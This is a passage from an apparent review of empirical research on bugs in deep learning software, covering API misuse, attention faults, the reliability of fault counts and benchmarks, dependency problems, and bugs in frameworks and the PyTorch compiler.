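| Algorithm | 15.2% |
| Concurrency (parallel tasks that interfere with each other) | 10.1% |
| Unhandled special case | 2.5% |
| Mismatched dimensions | 1.3% |

Logic errors include steps in the wrong order and wrong gradient calculations, so the missing gradient reset from the first section would probably count as one. Configuration errors include badly set hyperparameters. A developer of conventional software would recognise every name in this table except mismatched dimensions. This suggests that many ML bugs in established projects are familiar programming mistakes that happen to affect a model, though it may also be because the labels are broad enough to describe bugs in almost any program.

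Crashes were still the most common symptom, at 52.2 percent. Incorrect functionality, where the program runs without an error but behaves wrongly, accounted for 39.4 percent. Its share was 12 percent in the posts that Islam and colleagues read. Morovati and colleagues suggest that the growing use of machine learning between 2019 and 2022 may explain the rise.

A change of source and library could equally explain the rise from 12 to 39.4 percent. The 12 percent is an average over Stack Overflow posts, and people who post there often have an error message to ask about. In the GitHub fixes that Islam and colleagues examined, incorrect functionality ranged from 0 percent for Keras and TensorFlow to 59 percent for Theano, with Torch at 42 percent. Most of the later bugs came from PyTorch projects, and their 39.4 percent is close to the 2019 figure for Torch. The later figure is good evidence that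 silent failures are common in such projects, but it only weakly supports an increase.

### Functions called the wrong way

API misuse appears in all of these studies, but researchers define it differently. *Demystifying API misuses in deep learning applications* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a call that breaks the rules of the library version in use. If the call was correct when the developer wrote it and a later version changed the rules, the paper counts it as an API change instead.

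Yang and colleagues applied this definition to the 77 API bugs in the first catalogue and found that 14 were misclassified. Twelve bugs labelled as API changes were misuses, and two labelled as misuses were not. With these corrections, misuse rises from 33 bugs to 43 and becomes the most frequent cause in that catalogue, ahead of unsuitable models and API changes.

They then collected a new sample from popular TensorFlow projects. Four people each spent about 315 hours reading 3,639 code changes, and they found 143 misuses in 39 projects. The most common mistake, with 47 cases, was calling a function without first checking a condition it depends on, such as listing a folder's contents without checking that the folder exists. Arguments had the wrong type in 30 cases and the wrong value in 24.

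Only 49 of the 143 misuses involved a deep learning library. Another 76 involved general libraries, such as those that read files or fetch data from the internet, and 18 involved the project's own functions. Missing checks were typical of general libraries, while developers using deep learning libraries more often left out a necessary call or passed an argument of the wrong type. These arguments may be tensors with complicated structures.

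Overall, 132 of the misuses (92.3 percent) caused a crash. The rest, all but one of which involved a deep learning library, slowed the program, leaked memory, or made the result depend on which parallel task finished first. The crash rate was 80 percent for deep learning libraries and 99 percent for general ones. In one program that did not crash, a missing call left part of the work on the wrong device, and adding more GPUs made the program slower.

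Yang and colleagues also ran four widely used static analysers, which look for mistakes in code without running it. Together they caught 6 of the 143 misuses and missed every misuse of a deep learning library. Four of the six were the same simple mistake of calling `pickle.load()`, a standard Python function, on a file that wasn't opened in binary mode.

In a second study from the same year, a much smaller share of the faults caused crashes. *Demystifying and Detecting Misuses of Deep Learning APIs* (Wei, Harzevili and colleagues, 2024) examined 4,224 code changes in 200 popular projects and found 891 misuses of PyTorch and TensorFlow. Of these, 323 (36 percent) caused a crash, 281 made the program slow, 210 gave unexpected output and 64 produced a warning. An existing detector that searched for known patterns of misuse found 3 of the 891.

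The difference probably comes from what each group counted. PyTorch doesn't explain it, because only 39 percent of the TensorFlow misuses in this sample caused a crash. Wei and colleagues included 177 cases of outdated functions or names, which Yang and colleagues would mostly classify as API changes, and many of these produce only a warning. Wei and colleagues also included calls that work but waste time, such as an unnecessary transfer of data from the GPU to the CPU. If misuse is defined as breaking a library's rules, most misuses will crash, because libraries often check their own rules and stop when a caller breaks one.

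The most common causes in the larger sample were mistakes in managing devices (337 cases) and in converting data from one type or shape to another (246). A typical device mistake is to create a tensor without moving it to the GPU that holds the model. Wei and colleagues found that such mistakes caused most of the slow programs. Another 88 cases were mathematical mistakes, such as leaving out the small constant that stops a normalisation layer from dividing by zero. This is nearly the same mistake as the logarithm of zero in the 2018 catalogue.

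### Faults in attention

Most of these studies contain little about attention, the mechanism at the centre of today's language models. Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Taxonomy of Faults in Attention-Based Neural Networks*, using 555 faults from 96 projects. The faults were all reported between 2021 and 2024 on GitHub, Stack Overflow or the forums of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models.

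A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Attention lets it combine information from different tokens. For each token, the model calculates three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies one token's query by another's key to get a score, which measures how relevant the second token is to the first, and divides the score by the square root of the length of the lists. A function called softmax turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the average of the values, using these weights:

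attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

A model that learns to predict the next token must not use that token to make the prediction. The program prevents this with a mask, which sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before softmax, so that their weights become zero. Suppose the model is processing the second token of three, and the scores are 2, 1 and 3. The table shows what happens if the developer mistakenly applies the mask after softmax.

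| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (should be hidden) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 3 | |
| Weight, mask before softmax | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight, mask after softmax | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |

The third weight is zero either way, so the mask seems to work, and the program does not crash because all the shapes are correct. But in the faulty version the weights add up to only a third of what they should, and they still depend on the hidden token. If its score were 0 instead of 3, the first weight would be 0.67 instead of 0.24. The model can learn to use this information during training, and will do worse when it generates text, because the next token does not exist yet.

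Jahan and colleagues could place 27.6 percent of the 555 faults in the categories of Humbatova and colleagues. Another 20.4 percent were general programming mistakes. For the remaining 292 faults, about 52 percent, they created seven new categories:

| Category | Share of the 292 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 25.0% | The program applies the mask after softmax |
| Queries, keys, values and heads | 21.9% | The program splits a tensor wrongly between heads, the parallel copies of attention in one layer |
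| Kernels, the low-level programs that compute attention on a GPU | 18.5% | A kernel cannot handle the mask, so the library switches to a slower one without warning |
| Calculation of scores | 13.0% | The developer forgets to divide by √d |
| Positions of tokens | 11.6% | The text is longer than the 512 tokens on which the model was trained |
| Key-value cache, which stores results for earlier tokens | 7.9% | One GPU updates the cache while another still uses the old values |
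| Choice of attention variant | 2.1% | A default setting turns off the variant that the model was designed for |

Forgetting to divide by √d is a small omission with a large effect. If the lists have 64 numbers, √d is 8. Two scores that should be 1 and 0 after the division remain at 8 and 0, so softmax gives the first token more than 99.9 percent of the weight instead of 73 percent. The model still runs, and according to Jahan and colleagues, the result can look like overfitting, so a developer may look for more training data.

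These faults may not all be new. Jahan and colleagues checked 384 faults in older kinds of network and took the absence of any that matched the seven categories as confirmation that the categories were new. That result was almost guaranteed, because a network without attention has no attention mask to get wrong. They also grouped the faults by the component in which they occurred, so a tensor of the wrong shape inside attention counts as a new fault, even though the same mistake was the most common one in the older taxonomy's forum questions.

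The leading example from Jahan and colleagues fits an existing category. BERT, a language model from 2018, could produce wrong output when it reused stored results for earlier tokens, because the program did not update the relative positions of the new ones. Jahan and colleagues accept that this fault falls under "model" in the taxonomy of Humbatova and colleagues, but object that such a broad category doesn't help developers. Their criticism is fair and supports a more detailed list of attention faults, but it does not show that half the faults in attention-based networks are new. Many of those faults are mismatched shapes, steps in the wrong order, or calls that ignore a function's limits.

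The symptoms also look similar to those in earlier studies. Of the attention faults, 63.8 percent had explicit symptoms such as a crash, 21.9 percent were silent, and 14.2 percent were latent, becoming apparent only after long use or in rare conditions. The explicit share is almost the same as the share of errors in the 2018 catalogue (64 percent) and of crashes in the 2019 one (66 percent). It is higher than the share of crashes that Morovati and colleagues found (52.2 percent), although Jahan and colleagues report that silent and latent symptoms are about twice as common as in older networks.

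### The faults that keep coming back

The table below lists faults that at least two of these studies report. It leaves out insufficient training data and wrong labels because they came up in significant numbers only in the interviews by Humbatova and colleagues. This probably reflects the other studies' sources more than the rarity of these faults.

| Fault | Reported by | Typical symptom | Stage |
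|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor or input of the wrong shape | Zhang and colleagues; Islam and colleagues; Humbatova and colleagues; Jahan and colleagues | Crash with a message about shapes; occasionally wrong results | Model definition, first training steps |
| Missing or wrong preprocessing | Islam and colleagues; Humbatova and colleagues | Low accuracy or unstable training; sometimes a type error | Data preparation |
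| Unsuitable network structure or hyperparameters | Zhang and colleagues; Islam and colleagues; Humbatova and colleagues; Morovati and colleagues | Low accuracy, or a loss that stops falling | Model definition, training |
| Wrong loss calculation or optimizer | Zhang and colleagues; Islam and colleagues; Humbatova and colleagues | Accuracy that does not improve; sometimes a late crash | Training |
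| API misuse | Zhang and colleagues; Humbatova and colleagues; Yang and colleagues; Wei and colleagues | Crash, slow running or unexpected output | Any |
| API changed by a new version | Zhang and colleagues; Islam and colleagues; Wei and colleagues | Crash or warning | After an update |
| Wrong use of a GPU or its kernels | Humbatova and colleagues; Wei and colleagues; Jahan and colleagues | Crash or slow running | Training and use |
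| Faulty saving or loading of a model | Zhang and colleagues; Humbatova and colleagues; Morovati and colleagues | Crash, or a trained model that behaves like an untrained one | Between training and use |

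## How far can the published fault counts be trusted?

A fault enters one of these counts only if somebody noticed it and reported or remembered it, and a researcher then kept and labelled the report. Faults drop out at every step, some kinds far more often than others.

### Who reports a fault, and where

Humbatova and colleagues found that missing preprocessing was the only fault to rank in the top five in both written sources and interviews. The two lists differ largely because the team collected them differently.

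The researchers considered only Stack Overflow questions with an accepted answer, and kept the 1,000 most viewed for each framework. An accepted answer means that somebody solved the problem, so the sample omits faults that no stranger could diagnose. The most viewed questions are also often beginners' questions. One of the site's top answerers told the researchers that many come from people who are "extremely new to linear algebra". Because the limit was the same for each framework, the sample included nearly all of the 1,007 eligible PyTorch questions but only a tenth of the 9,935 about TensorFlow.

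Jahangirova and colleagues point out that developers often commit a model to GitHub only once it performs well, so GitHub has no record of the bad settings and mislabelled batches they corrected along the way.

The interviews fill part of that gap, but they depend on 20 people, 12 of them personal contacts of the researchers. The interviewers began with an open question and then asked about topics such as training data, model structure, hyperparameters, loss functions and hardware. Nobody mentioned an API fault, perhaps partly because APIs were not among the topics the paper lists. Prompting can't fully explain this, because hardware was on the list and only one GPU fault came up. People probably also remember a labelling problem that took a month to fix better than a misspelt argument they fixed in a minute.

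Islam and colleagues compared the root causes of bugs in two written sources, GitHub and Stack Overflow, and their results were more reassuring. They found a significant difference only for API misuse. But they compared just five libraries, so their test could have missed large differences. For TensorFlow and Keras, API changes were a far more common root cause in GitHub fixes than in Stack Overflow posts.

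No source includes silent bugs that nobody noticed. Suppose a project has 100 bugs that crash and 100 that are silent, and its developers notice and report every crash but only 40 of the silent bugs. A perfect count of the reports would show that 71 percent of bugs cause a crash, when the true figure is 50 percent. Nobody knows what share of silent bugs developers notice, so the published crash rates can't be corrected.

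### What the filters remove

For the GitHub part of their taxonomy, Humbatova and colleagues chose the 100 busiest projects for each framework and collected 8,577 issues and pull requests and 28,423 commits that seemed to concern a fix. They read 100 of these items at random and found that 97 were about general programming bugs unrelated to using the framework.

The researchers kept only items that contained at least one of 105 deep learning words, such as "layer" or "tensor", which left 3,373. This made the reading manageable but removed the general bugs, so nobody can use the taxonomy to work out what share of a project's bugs is specific to deep learning. The taxonomy's share of training faults, for example, is a share of a total that excludes general bugs.

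Humbatova and colleagues found 3 relevant items in 100, while Morovati and colleagues found that 48 percent of bugs were ML bugs, but the two groups used different criteria. If a loop in the training code stops one batch too early, Humbatova and colleagues discard the bug as a general mistake, because any program can contain such a loop. Morovati and colleagues count it as an ML bug because it affects the model. If ML code contains many ordinary mistakes like this one, that would explain both results.

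Other filters removed whole kinds of fault. Humbatova and colleagues dropped forum questions with "install" or "build" in the title and faults caused by a new library version. Morovati and colleagues dropped reports that nobody could reproduce, which probably removed some bugs that appear only in certain training runs. They discarded 41 percent of their sample, but such heavy filtering is not unique to deep learning. They cite an earlier study in which developers had fixed, or considered fixing, only 58 percent of the issues raised for the programming tool Eclipse and 44 percent of those for the browser Firefox.

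The numbers left after filtering are small. Humbatova and colleagues sorted 149 faults from written sources into 65 types. The fifth most common type had six cases, or 4 percent, and sampling error alone gives that figure a range of roughly 2 to 9 percent. The list of types was also still growing when they stopped. Their last round of reading added 13 new types, and the interviews added 27 more.

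### Do people agree on the labels?

Researchers usually have several people label the same reports and then measure their agreement. Simple percentages can mislead, because people who label at random will sometimes agree. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for three or more raters, corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over all items. Pₑ is the share expected if everyone assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions, and it equals the sum of the squares of those proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

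If three people sort reports into ML and non-ML and use each label half the time, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If pairs of them agree on 72 percent of reports, kappa is (0.72 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.44. When nine labels in ten are "non-ML", chance agreement rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and pairs must agree on 90 percent of reports to reach the same kappa. On a common scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are fair, from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, and above 0.80 almost perfect.

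Morovati and colleagues published their kappa for each stage, including the poor early ones:

| What three people had to decide | First round | Second round | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this project an ML-based system? | 33% | 89.9% | 87.7% |
| Is this an ML bug? | 44.8% | 89.6% | 89.7% |
| What was the root cause? | 30% | 86.5% | 88.4% |
| What was the symptom? | 84.9% | 89.7% | 97.2% |

The first rounds covered 45 projects, 40 reports and 20 bugs. After each one, the three raters met, settled their rules and labelled again. Part of the increase in agreement in the second round means little, because they had just discussed the same items. The high agreement on the remaining items is more reassuring, but the final figures show only that three people had learned to apply the same rules. The first-round figures are a better guide to how well people would agree if they had the published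 categories but couldn't discuss them. By that measure, symptoms are much easier to label consistently than causes, so a count of crashes deserves more trust than a count of root causes.

The interview data also have a weakness, because the two team members who read each transcript for Humbatova and colleagues often marked different passages as describing a fault. They gave the same passage different labels in only 6 of 297 cases, but in 196 cases only one of them had marked the passage. A third person kept 146 of these 196, and they make up more than half of the 226 interview faults.

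### Misuse, or a change of version?

Agreement between research teams is a harder test than agreement within one team. Yang and colleagues rejected 14 of 77 API labels (18 percent) in the 2018 TensorFlow catalogue and 7 of 20 (35 percent) in the taxonomy of Humbatova and colleagues. In both, most of the disputed cases were misuses that the original team had labelled as something else.

In their abstract, Yang and colleagues present this as 18 to 35 percent of real API misuses, but the 77 and the 20 include every API-related bug. The original teams had missed 12 of the 43 misuses (28 percent) and 6 of the 15 (40 percent) that Yang and colleagues recognised.

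"Mislabelled" may also be too strong. One of Yang and colleagues' examples is a call to `tf.concat`, which joins tensors, with its arguments in the wrong order. The 2018 catalogue lists it as an API change, while Yang and colleagues call it a misuse. TensorFlow 1.0 reversed the order of those arguments, so the call may have been correct when first written. Only the line's history could show whether it was. Moving bugs between these two categories changes which one ranks first, but not their combined total of 77 API-related bugs, 44 percent of the catalogue.

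Fault counts also depend on whether a group of mistakes is counted as one fault or several. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) lists nine real faults from Stack Overflow, seven of which combine several mistakes. One involves the optimizer, the loss function, the batch size, the activation function and the number of passes through the data. If each mistake is counted separately, the nine faults become 24. Some of those 24 may not be mistakes, because people who answer such questions often suggest several changes at once and nobody tests which were necessary.

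### Real faults that are not quite real

Researchers also collect faults into benchmarks, which pair each faulty program with a corrected one so that others can test debugging tools. Jahangirova and colleagues checked 490 faults from five benchmarks against the forum posts and code changes they came from. They excluded 176, some because the source had disappeared and others because they were not faults in a deep learning system. Seven cases from one benchmark contained no bug, and their "faulty" and "fixed" programs were identical or differed only in trivial ways such as variable names.

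They tested the other 314 against four conditions:

| Condition | Faults that met it |
|---|---|
| The faulty code matches the source | 254 |
| The fix matches the source | 245 |
| The training data match the source | 147 |
| The training data are realistic | 109 |
| All four | 58 (18.5%) |

Some mismatches could change what a tool finds. For 11 faults in the DeepFD benchmark, the faulty version was missing 20 percent of the training data, which the fixed version restored. So if a developer had asked about a loss function, for example, the benchmark's builders had added a second cause to the problem.

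The criteria behind the 18.5 percent figure are too strict for one kind of fault. Almost half of the 314 faults come from a benchmark of tensor-shape mistakes, which cause the same crash whether the data are real photographs or random numbers. Jahangirova and colleagues therefore dropped the two data conditions for that benchmark before trying to reproduce any faults, and 165 of the 314 (53 percent) qualified.

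Researchers reproduced 86 of the 165 faults, or 52 percent. To count a crash as reproduced, they required the faulty program to fail and the fixed one to run. For poor accuracy, they ran both versions 20 times and required a statistically significant improvement from the fix. Forty of the 79 failed reproductions were due to old software versions, so they are weak evidence about whether the original faults were real. The eleven cases in which a fix improved accuracy, but not significantly, are more troubling, because the supposed fault may have made little difference.

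Other teams have applied different rules to the same material. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* kept only nine DeepFD faults after a reproduction check, while a later study of artificial faults, described below, kept 25. The later study accepted at least one case in which the faulty and fixed models both scored 100 percent.

The newest benchmark, *AIFaultBench*, has a much higher reproduction rate. Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2026) reproduced 652 of 770 bugs (84.7 percent) from 105 projects, allowing three hours for each. They required three successful attempts, with the exact error message for a crash or a result within 5 percent of the reported value for a silent bug. The higher rate doesn't show that faults have become easier to reproduce since 2024, because Shah and colleagues chose reports that scored well for completeness and had to reproduce only the failure, without showing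 that a fix cured it. The completeness score counted an error message or similar evidence, which probably favours crashes. Shah and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark's proportions as the real frequency of faults.

That warning applies even more to the older benchmarks. In the five that Jahangirova and colleagues checked, the most common fault was a wrong activation function, which 57 percent of the developers surveyed by Humbatova and colleagues said they had never encountered. More than half of the bugs with realistic data used MNIST, a beginner's set of handwritten digits. These problems matter most for claims about debugging tools, which a later section examines. They undermine the counts in the previous section less, because researchers made those counts from the original reports.

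### Do artificial faults resemble real ones?

Since reproducible faults are scarce, many researchers plant faults in working programs and call the results mutants. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared mutants with 86 real faults. They made some mutants by planting faults before training, for example by corrupting labels or lowering the learning rate, and then retraining the model. They made others by changing the trained model directly, for example by adding noise to its weights, which takes far less computation because it needs no retraining.

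They trained every version five times. For each test input, they recorded the share of runs in which the correct model was right and the altered one was wrong. Take three inputs:

| Input | Real fault | Mutant | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Coupling strength is the sum of the lower values divided by the mutant's total, here 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8. It is high when inputs that expose the mutant also expose the real fault. Overlap is the sum of the lower values divided by the sum of the higher ones, here 0.8 / 2.2 = 0.36. It is low because the mutant causes no error on input B, where the real fault usually does.

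Mutants planted before training equalled or exceeded those planted after training in median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults, and in median overlap for 64. They were still not close copies of the faults, with a median overlap of only about 0.15 to 0.25, depending on the kind of change. For mutants planted after training, median overlap stayed below 0.20. Both methods did worst on data faults, which interviewees mention but code repositories rarely show.

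Some of the "real" faults in this comparison are open to doubt. Sixty-seven came from three of the benchmarks that Jahangirova and colleagues had checked. They found only 37 faults in total that met all four conditions, so at least 30 of the 67 had not met them. The other 19 were flawed datasets, for which Ahmed and colleagues supplied their own network and treated the best-scoring cleaning method as the fix. Ahmed and colleagues also left out faults that cause crashes. The low overlap may therefore be partly due to the real faults and not only to the mutants.

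Mutants also cover a limited range of faults. Jahangirova and colleagues found that a leading tool could fully recreate only 68 of their 314 bugs (22 percent), largely because it cannot produce shape mistakes and works only with Keras. A set of mutants contains the faults its makers chose to plant, so it provides no evidence about which faults are common.

### Which conclusions survive?

Even a biased sample can prove that a fault occurs. Several teams using different sources found wrong shapes, faulty preprocessing, unsuitable settings and misused functions, and no filter or labelling dispute could have created all of these findings. The contrast between sources is also reliable. For example, the gap in shape mistakes between written sources and interviews is much too wide for sampling error or a few disputed labels to explain.

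Exact rankings of faults are unreliable, especially when the order depends on where one category ends and the next begins. Comparisons over time are also unreliable, because later researchers changed the sources, frameworks and definitions all at once. The finding that most deep learning bugs cause a crash applies only to reported bugs. The published counts also cannot be used to estimate what share of a project's bugs is specific to deep learning.

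### Do company records agree?

The main evidence from companies is a 2020 study of failed deep learning jobs, which are programs submitted to run on shared machines, at Microsoft. According to a summary in *Rise of Distributed Deep Learning Training in the Big Model Era* (2021), 48 percent of the failures arose in the interaction with the platform rather than in the code's logic. Most of these came from differences between the developer's computer and the platform. For example, a script might look for a file that exists only on a laptop.

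Such failures rarely appear in the open-source taxonomies, partly because the data was filtered. Humbatova and colleagues removed installation questions and version problems before counting. Morovati and colleagues used software to group the text of ML bug fixes by topic, and the largest topic was requirements and dependencies, at 19 percent. Open-source developers evidently have trouble with their environments too, though we can't tell from these figures whether they have less of it than Microsoft's developers.

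The two kinds of evidence agree better on faults specific to deep learning. At Microsoft, these faults came mainly from unsuitable model parameters or structures and from misunderstandings of framework APIs, both of which also rank high in the 2018 catalogue. Yang and colleagues report that API misuse made up 21 percent of the deep learning bugs in the Microsoft study, close to the catalogue's original 19 percent. However, the Microsoft figure includes incompatible versions, which the catalogue counted separately, so the match is weaker than it looks.

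Outsiders can rarely check company data. For example, the developers of a tool for finding TensorFlow bugs in industrial programs could not release the 60 programs they had tested it on. Records of failed jobs also miss silent bugs, as forums do. The platform records a job as successful if it runs to the end, even if the model it produces is bad.

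## What goes wrong in the frameworks, libraries and hardware underneath?

Nearly half of the job failures in Microsoft's 2020 records occurred in the interaction between a program and the platform it ran on. When the digit classifier multiplies its 32×784 array of images by its 784×10 array of weights, the developer writes one short line of code, and the platform's many layers of software and hardware, built by other people, carry it out.

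| Layer | Its part in the multiplication | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Checks shapes and types, and records the step so that it can calculate gradients later | PyTorch, TensorFlow |
| Compiler (optional) | Merges the step with neighbouring ones and generates faster code | `torch.compile` |
| Numerical library | Supplies a fast routine for this kind of arithmetic | cuBLAS, cuDNN |
| GPU platform and driver | Pass the routine and the data to the GPU | CUDA, Nvidia's driver |
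| GPU | Does the arithmetic | Nvidia's cards |
| Cluster | Assigns GPUs to jobs and connects the machines | Kubernetes, InfiniBand |

A deep learning system also relies on Python and an operating system. Different organisations make these parts and update them on their own schedules, so a combination of versions that worked last month may not work today.

### Parts that do not fit together

One developer installed a pre-release version of TensorFlow 1.2 and CUDA 8.0 on a Windows 7 computer. The graphics card had a compute capability (Nvidia's version number for a GPU's design) of 2.1, but this TensorFlow release needed at least 3.0, so the set-up did not recognise the card as a valid GPU. The problem appeared in TensorFlow, but the cause was a mismatch with the hardware, and no change to the model's code would have solved it.

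A dependency is any software or hardware a program needs to run, and a dependency bug is a mistake in choosing, installing or maintaining one. In *Demystifying Dependency Bugs in Deep Learning Stack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) read 3,814 Stack Overflow posts and 1,763 GitHub issues and found 446 such bugs. In 227 of them (50.9 percent), the symptom appeared in a different dependency from the one that introduced the bug.

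The driver layer, which in this study includes CUDA and cuDNN, shows the pattern most clearly. Ninety-four of the bugs began there, but only 14 appeared there. Sixty of the bugs that began in CUDA or cuDNN appeared in TensorFlow. Developers introduced 91 percent of the bugs while setting up their environment, but only 38 percent appeared at that stage. Most of the others appeared while developers were writing the application, when they had more reason to suspect the new code. The person asking for help suggested which dependency was responsible in only 74 of the 446 cases.

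The figure of one half is partly due to the type of bug. About 80 percent of the cases involved a broken constraint between two or more dependencies, such as a library that needs a newer driver, and the dependency that fails is often not the one that has to be changed. Huang and colleagues also kept only posts and issues that mentioned a version number, which favours version problems, and only posts with an accepted answer. Nearly all of the 446 bugs caused obvious failures, and only 23 showed up as odd behaviour such as abnormal accuracy.

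Changing a version was part of the fix for 312 of the bugs. Developers upgraded in 188 cases and downgraded in 122, so installing the newest versions does not always work. For example, one error came from a bug that existed only in TensorFlow 1.5, and moving to 1.4 or 1.6 avoided it.

### Bugs inside the frameworks

That TensorFlow error was a bug in the framework itself. Frameworks are large programs (TensorFlow had about three million lines of code in 2021), and their developers make many of the same mistakes as their users.

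*Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,000 bugs fixed between June 2018 and October 2021, with 250 each from TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and Deeplearning4j. Of these bugs, 51.4 percent caused crashes, 24.3 percent produced wrong results without a crash, and 18.8 percent caused failures to build or install the framework. The table gives the six most common causes, followed by numerical mistakes, which were rarer but mostly silent.

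| Cause | Bugs | Crash | Wrong result without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly implemented algorithm | 152 | 94 | 40 |
| Wrong data type | 142 | 95 | 32 |
| Misconfiguration | 134 | 8 | 3 |
| Wrong tensor shape | 122 | 80 | 39 |
| API misuse | 118 | 60 | 36 |
| Incompatible environment | 86 | 49 | 8 |
| Numerical mistake | 34 | 11 | 21 |

One of the numerical mistakes was a wrong sign in MXNet. Programmers often use negative numbers to count back from the end of an array, so that −1 means the last position. In an array of ten items numbered 0 to 9, the program should convert −1 to 10 + (−1) = 9. MXNet's code subtracted instead of adding, which gives 10 − (−1) = 11, beyond the end of the array.

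Almost a third of the shape mistakes were silent. PyTorch, for instance, once padded images along the wrong dimensions, and later steps calculated with the wrong values. In the API misuses, the framework's own developers had called a function wrongly. TensorFlow's code for finding an image's dimensions, for example, called a function that also started to decompress the image, which made the code more than 50 times slower on some files.

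Crashes make up 63 percent of the bugs that remain after excluding build failures, which have no equivalent in programs that use a framework. That is close to the 64 and 66 percent in the early catalogues of bugs in users' programs. The share of silent bugs varies more between frameworks, at 32 percent for PyTorch and 17 percent for TensorFlow, so the overall 24.3 percent depends on giving the four frameworks equal weight. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between PyTorch and TensorFlow mainly to PyTorch's code for exporting models to ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks.

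Most bugs in deep learning frameworks can be reproduced reliably. In *An Empirical Study of Fault Triggers in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Du, Sui and colleagues (2022) classified 3,555 bug reports for TensorFlow, MXNet and Baidu's PaddlePaddle. Only 42 to 51 percent of the reports, depending on the framework, described actual bugs, and more than two-thirds of those bugs appeared every time under the same conditions. Most of the others depended on factors such as timing, the surrounding system or how long the program had been running, and took longer to fix.

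One bug in that collection concerned numerical precision. To save memory, programs often store numbers in a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504. An MXNet function calculated the length of a vector by squaring its entries, adding the squares and taking the square root. If the vector has the single entry 256, its length is 256, which fits in this format. But 256² is 65,536, which is too large, so the calculation fails at the squaring step. The person who reported the bug got "not a number" as the result. The usual remedy is to add the squares in a format with a wider range.

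Between 5 and 14 percent of the bugs, depending on the framework, were regressions, in which a code change broke something that used to work.

### Silent bugs in Keras

Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, studied only silent bugs. They read 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras and found 77 reproducible silent bugs that developers had fixed.

| What was wrong | Share of the 77 | Example |
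|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 29.9% | The average loss ignored the size of the last batch |
| Parameter setting | 20.8% | Setting the learning rate to zero did not stop a weight from changing |
| Displayed message | 19.5% | A progress bar printed hundreds of thousands of equals signs |
| Saving or reloading | 13.0% | Reported accuracy fell after the user saved and reloaded a model |
| Output shape | 7.8% | Keras reported the wrong shape for a user's own layer |
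| Speed or memory | 5.2% | Repeated evaluation used more and more memory |
| Model structure | 3.9% | Reusing a model inside another created duplicate layers |

The loss example has three training items and a batch size of two. The first batch contains two items with an average loss of 10, and the second contains one item with a loss of 9. The correct average is (2 × 10 + 1 × 9) / 3 = 9.67, but Keras averaged the two batches and reported (10 + 9) / 2 = 9.5. The gradients were correct, so the model trained normally and only the reported loss was wrong.

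The save-and-reload example may be less serious than it looks. Keras reported 100 percent accuracy for the user's model before saving and 50 percent after reloading. Tambon and colleagues attribute the drop to altered weights and give the bug the highest of their four impact ratings. But the user's printout shows a loss of zero before and after, which is possible only if the model gave every right answer a probability of practically 1, and so got them all right. The reloaded model was therefore probably sound and the fault was in how Keras calculated its accuracy, though a user who believed the printed figure could have discarded a good model.

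As these cases show, silent bugs vary widely in severity. Tambon and colleagues also surveyed 103 developers, and 72.8 percent considered silent bugs a bigger problem than bugs that cause errors or hangs. The researchers had sent 4,187 invitations and advertised on Reddit, so people who had already suffered from silent bugs may have been more likely to reply.

### When compiling changes the answer

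PyTorch normally runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it. To make a model faster, a developer can pass it to `torch.compile`, which records the model's operations as a graph, merges and rearranges them, and generates low-level code for the GPU or CPU. The compiled model should give the same answers as the original, apart from small rounding differences.

*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 116 bugs in which the compiler, `torch.compile`, silently gave wrong answers. One involved a model that stored the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 and returned the next one on each call. Six calls to the compiled model returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. To save time, `torch.compile` reuses an earlier graph if certain checks detect no relevant change. Those checks did not cover the model's internal counter, so the last two calls used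 an outdated graph. Calling the model only once in a test would not have revealed the bug.

| Part of the compiler | Bugs | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Translating operations into low-level code | 44 | Wrong handling of extreme values or unusual settings |
| Managing memory | 39 | A change to shared data does not reach every variable that uses it |
| Recording and reusing graphs | 23 | The graph leaves out part of what the program does |
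| Other | 10 | An unsuitable setting in another compiler, or lost precision |

The most common memory problem involves variables that share data. Suppose `x` contains −1 and `y` refers to the same place in memory. If the program replaces the value in `y` with its absolute value, `x` should become 1 too. In one bug, the compiled program changed `y` but left `x` at −1. Among the graph bugs, the compiler sometimes deleted a call that set the starting point for random numbers, because the call produced no output and so looked unnecessary.

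Compiler bugs can make a model give wrong answers, and one such bug prevented a language model, OLMo, from training properly. Between April 2024 and April 2025, PyTorch's developers marked 296 bug reports as high priority. Of these, 138 were about the compiler, including 57 about wrong answers from compiled models (19 percent of all high-priority reports and 41 percent of those about the compiler). Li and colleagues contrast the 41 percent with an earlier study of other compilers, in which 26 percent of bugs led to wrong outputs.

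The comparison is weak because PyTorch's developers choose which reports to mark as priority, and they may well choose silent errors more often. When Li and colleagues filtered reports for their own collection, they found 1,582 about compiler bugs over two years, of which 253 (16 percent) concerned wrong answers. So the high share among priority reports probably reflects how seriously the developers take such bugs more than how common they are.

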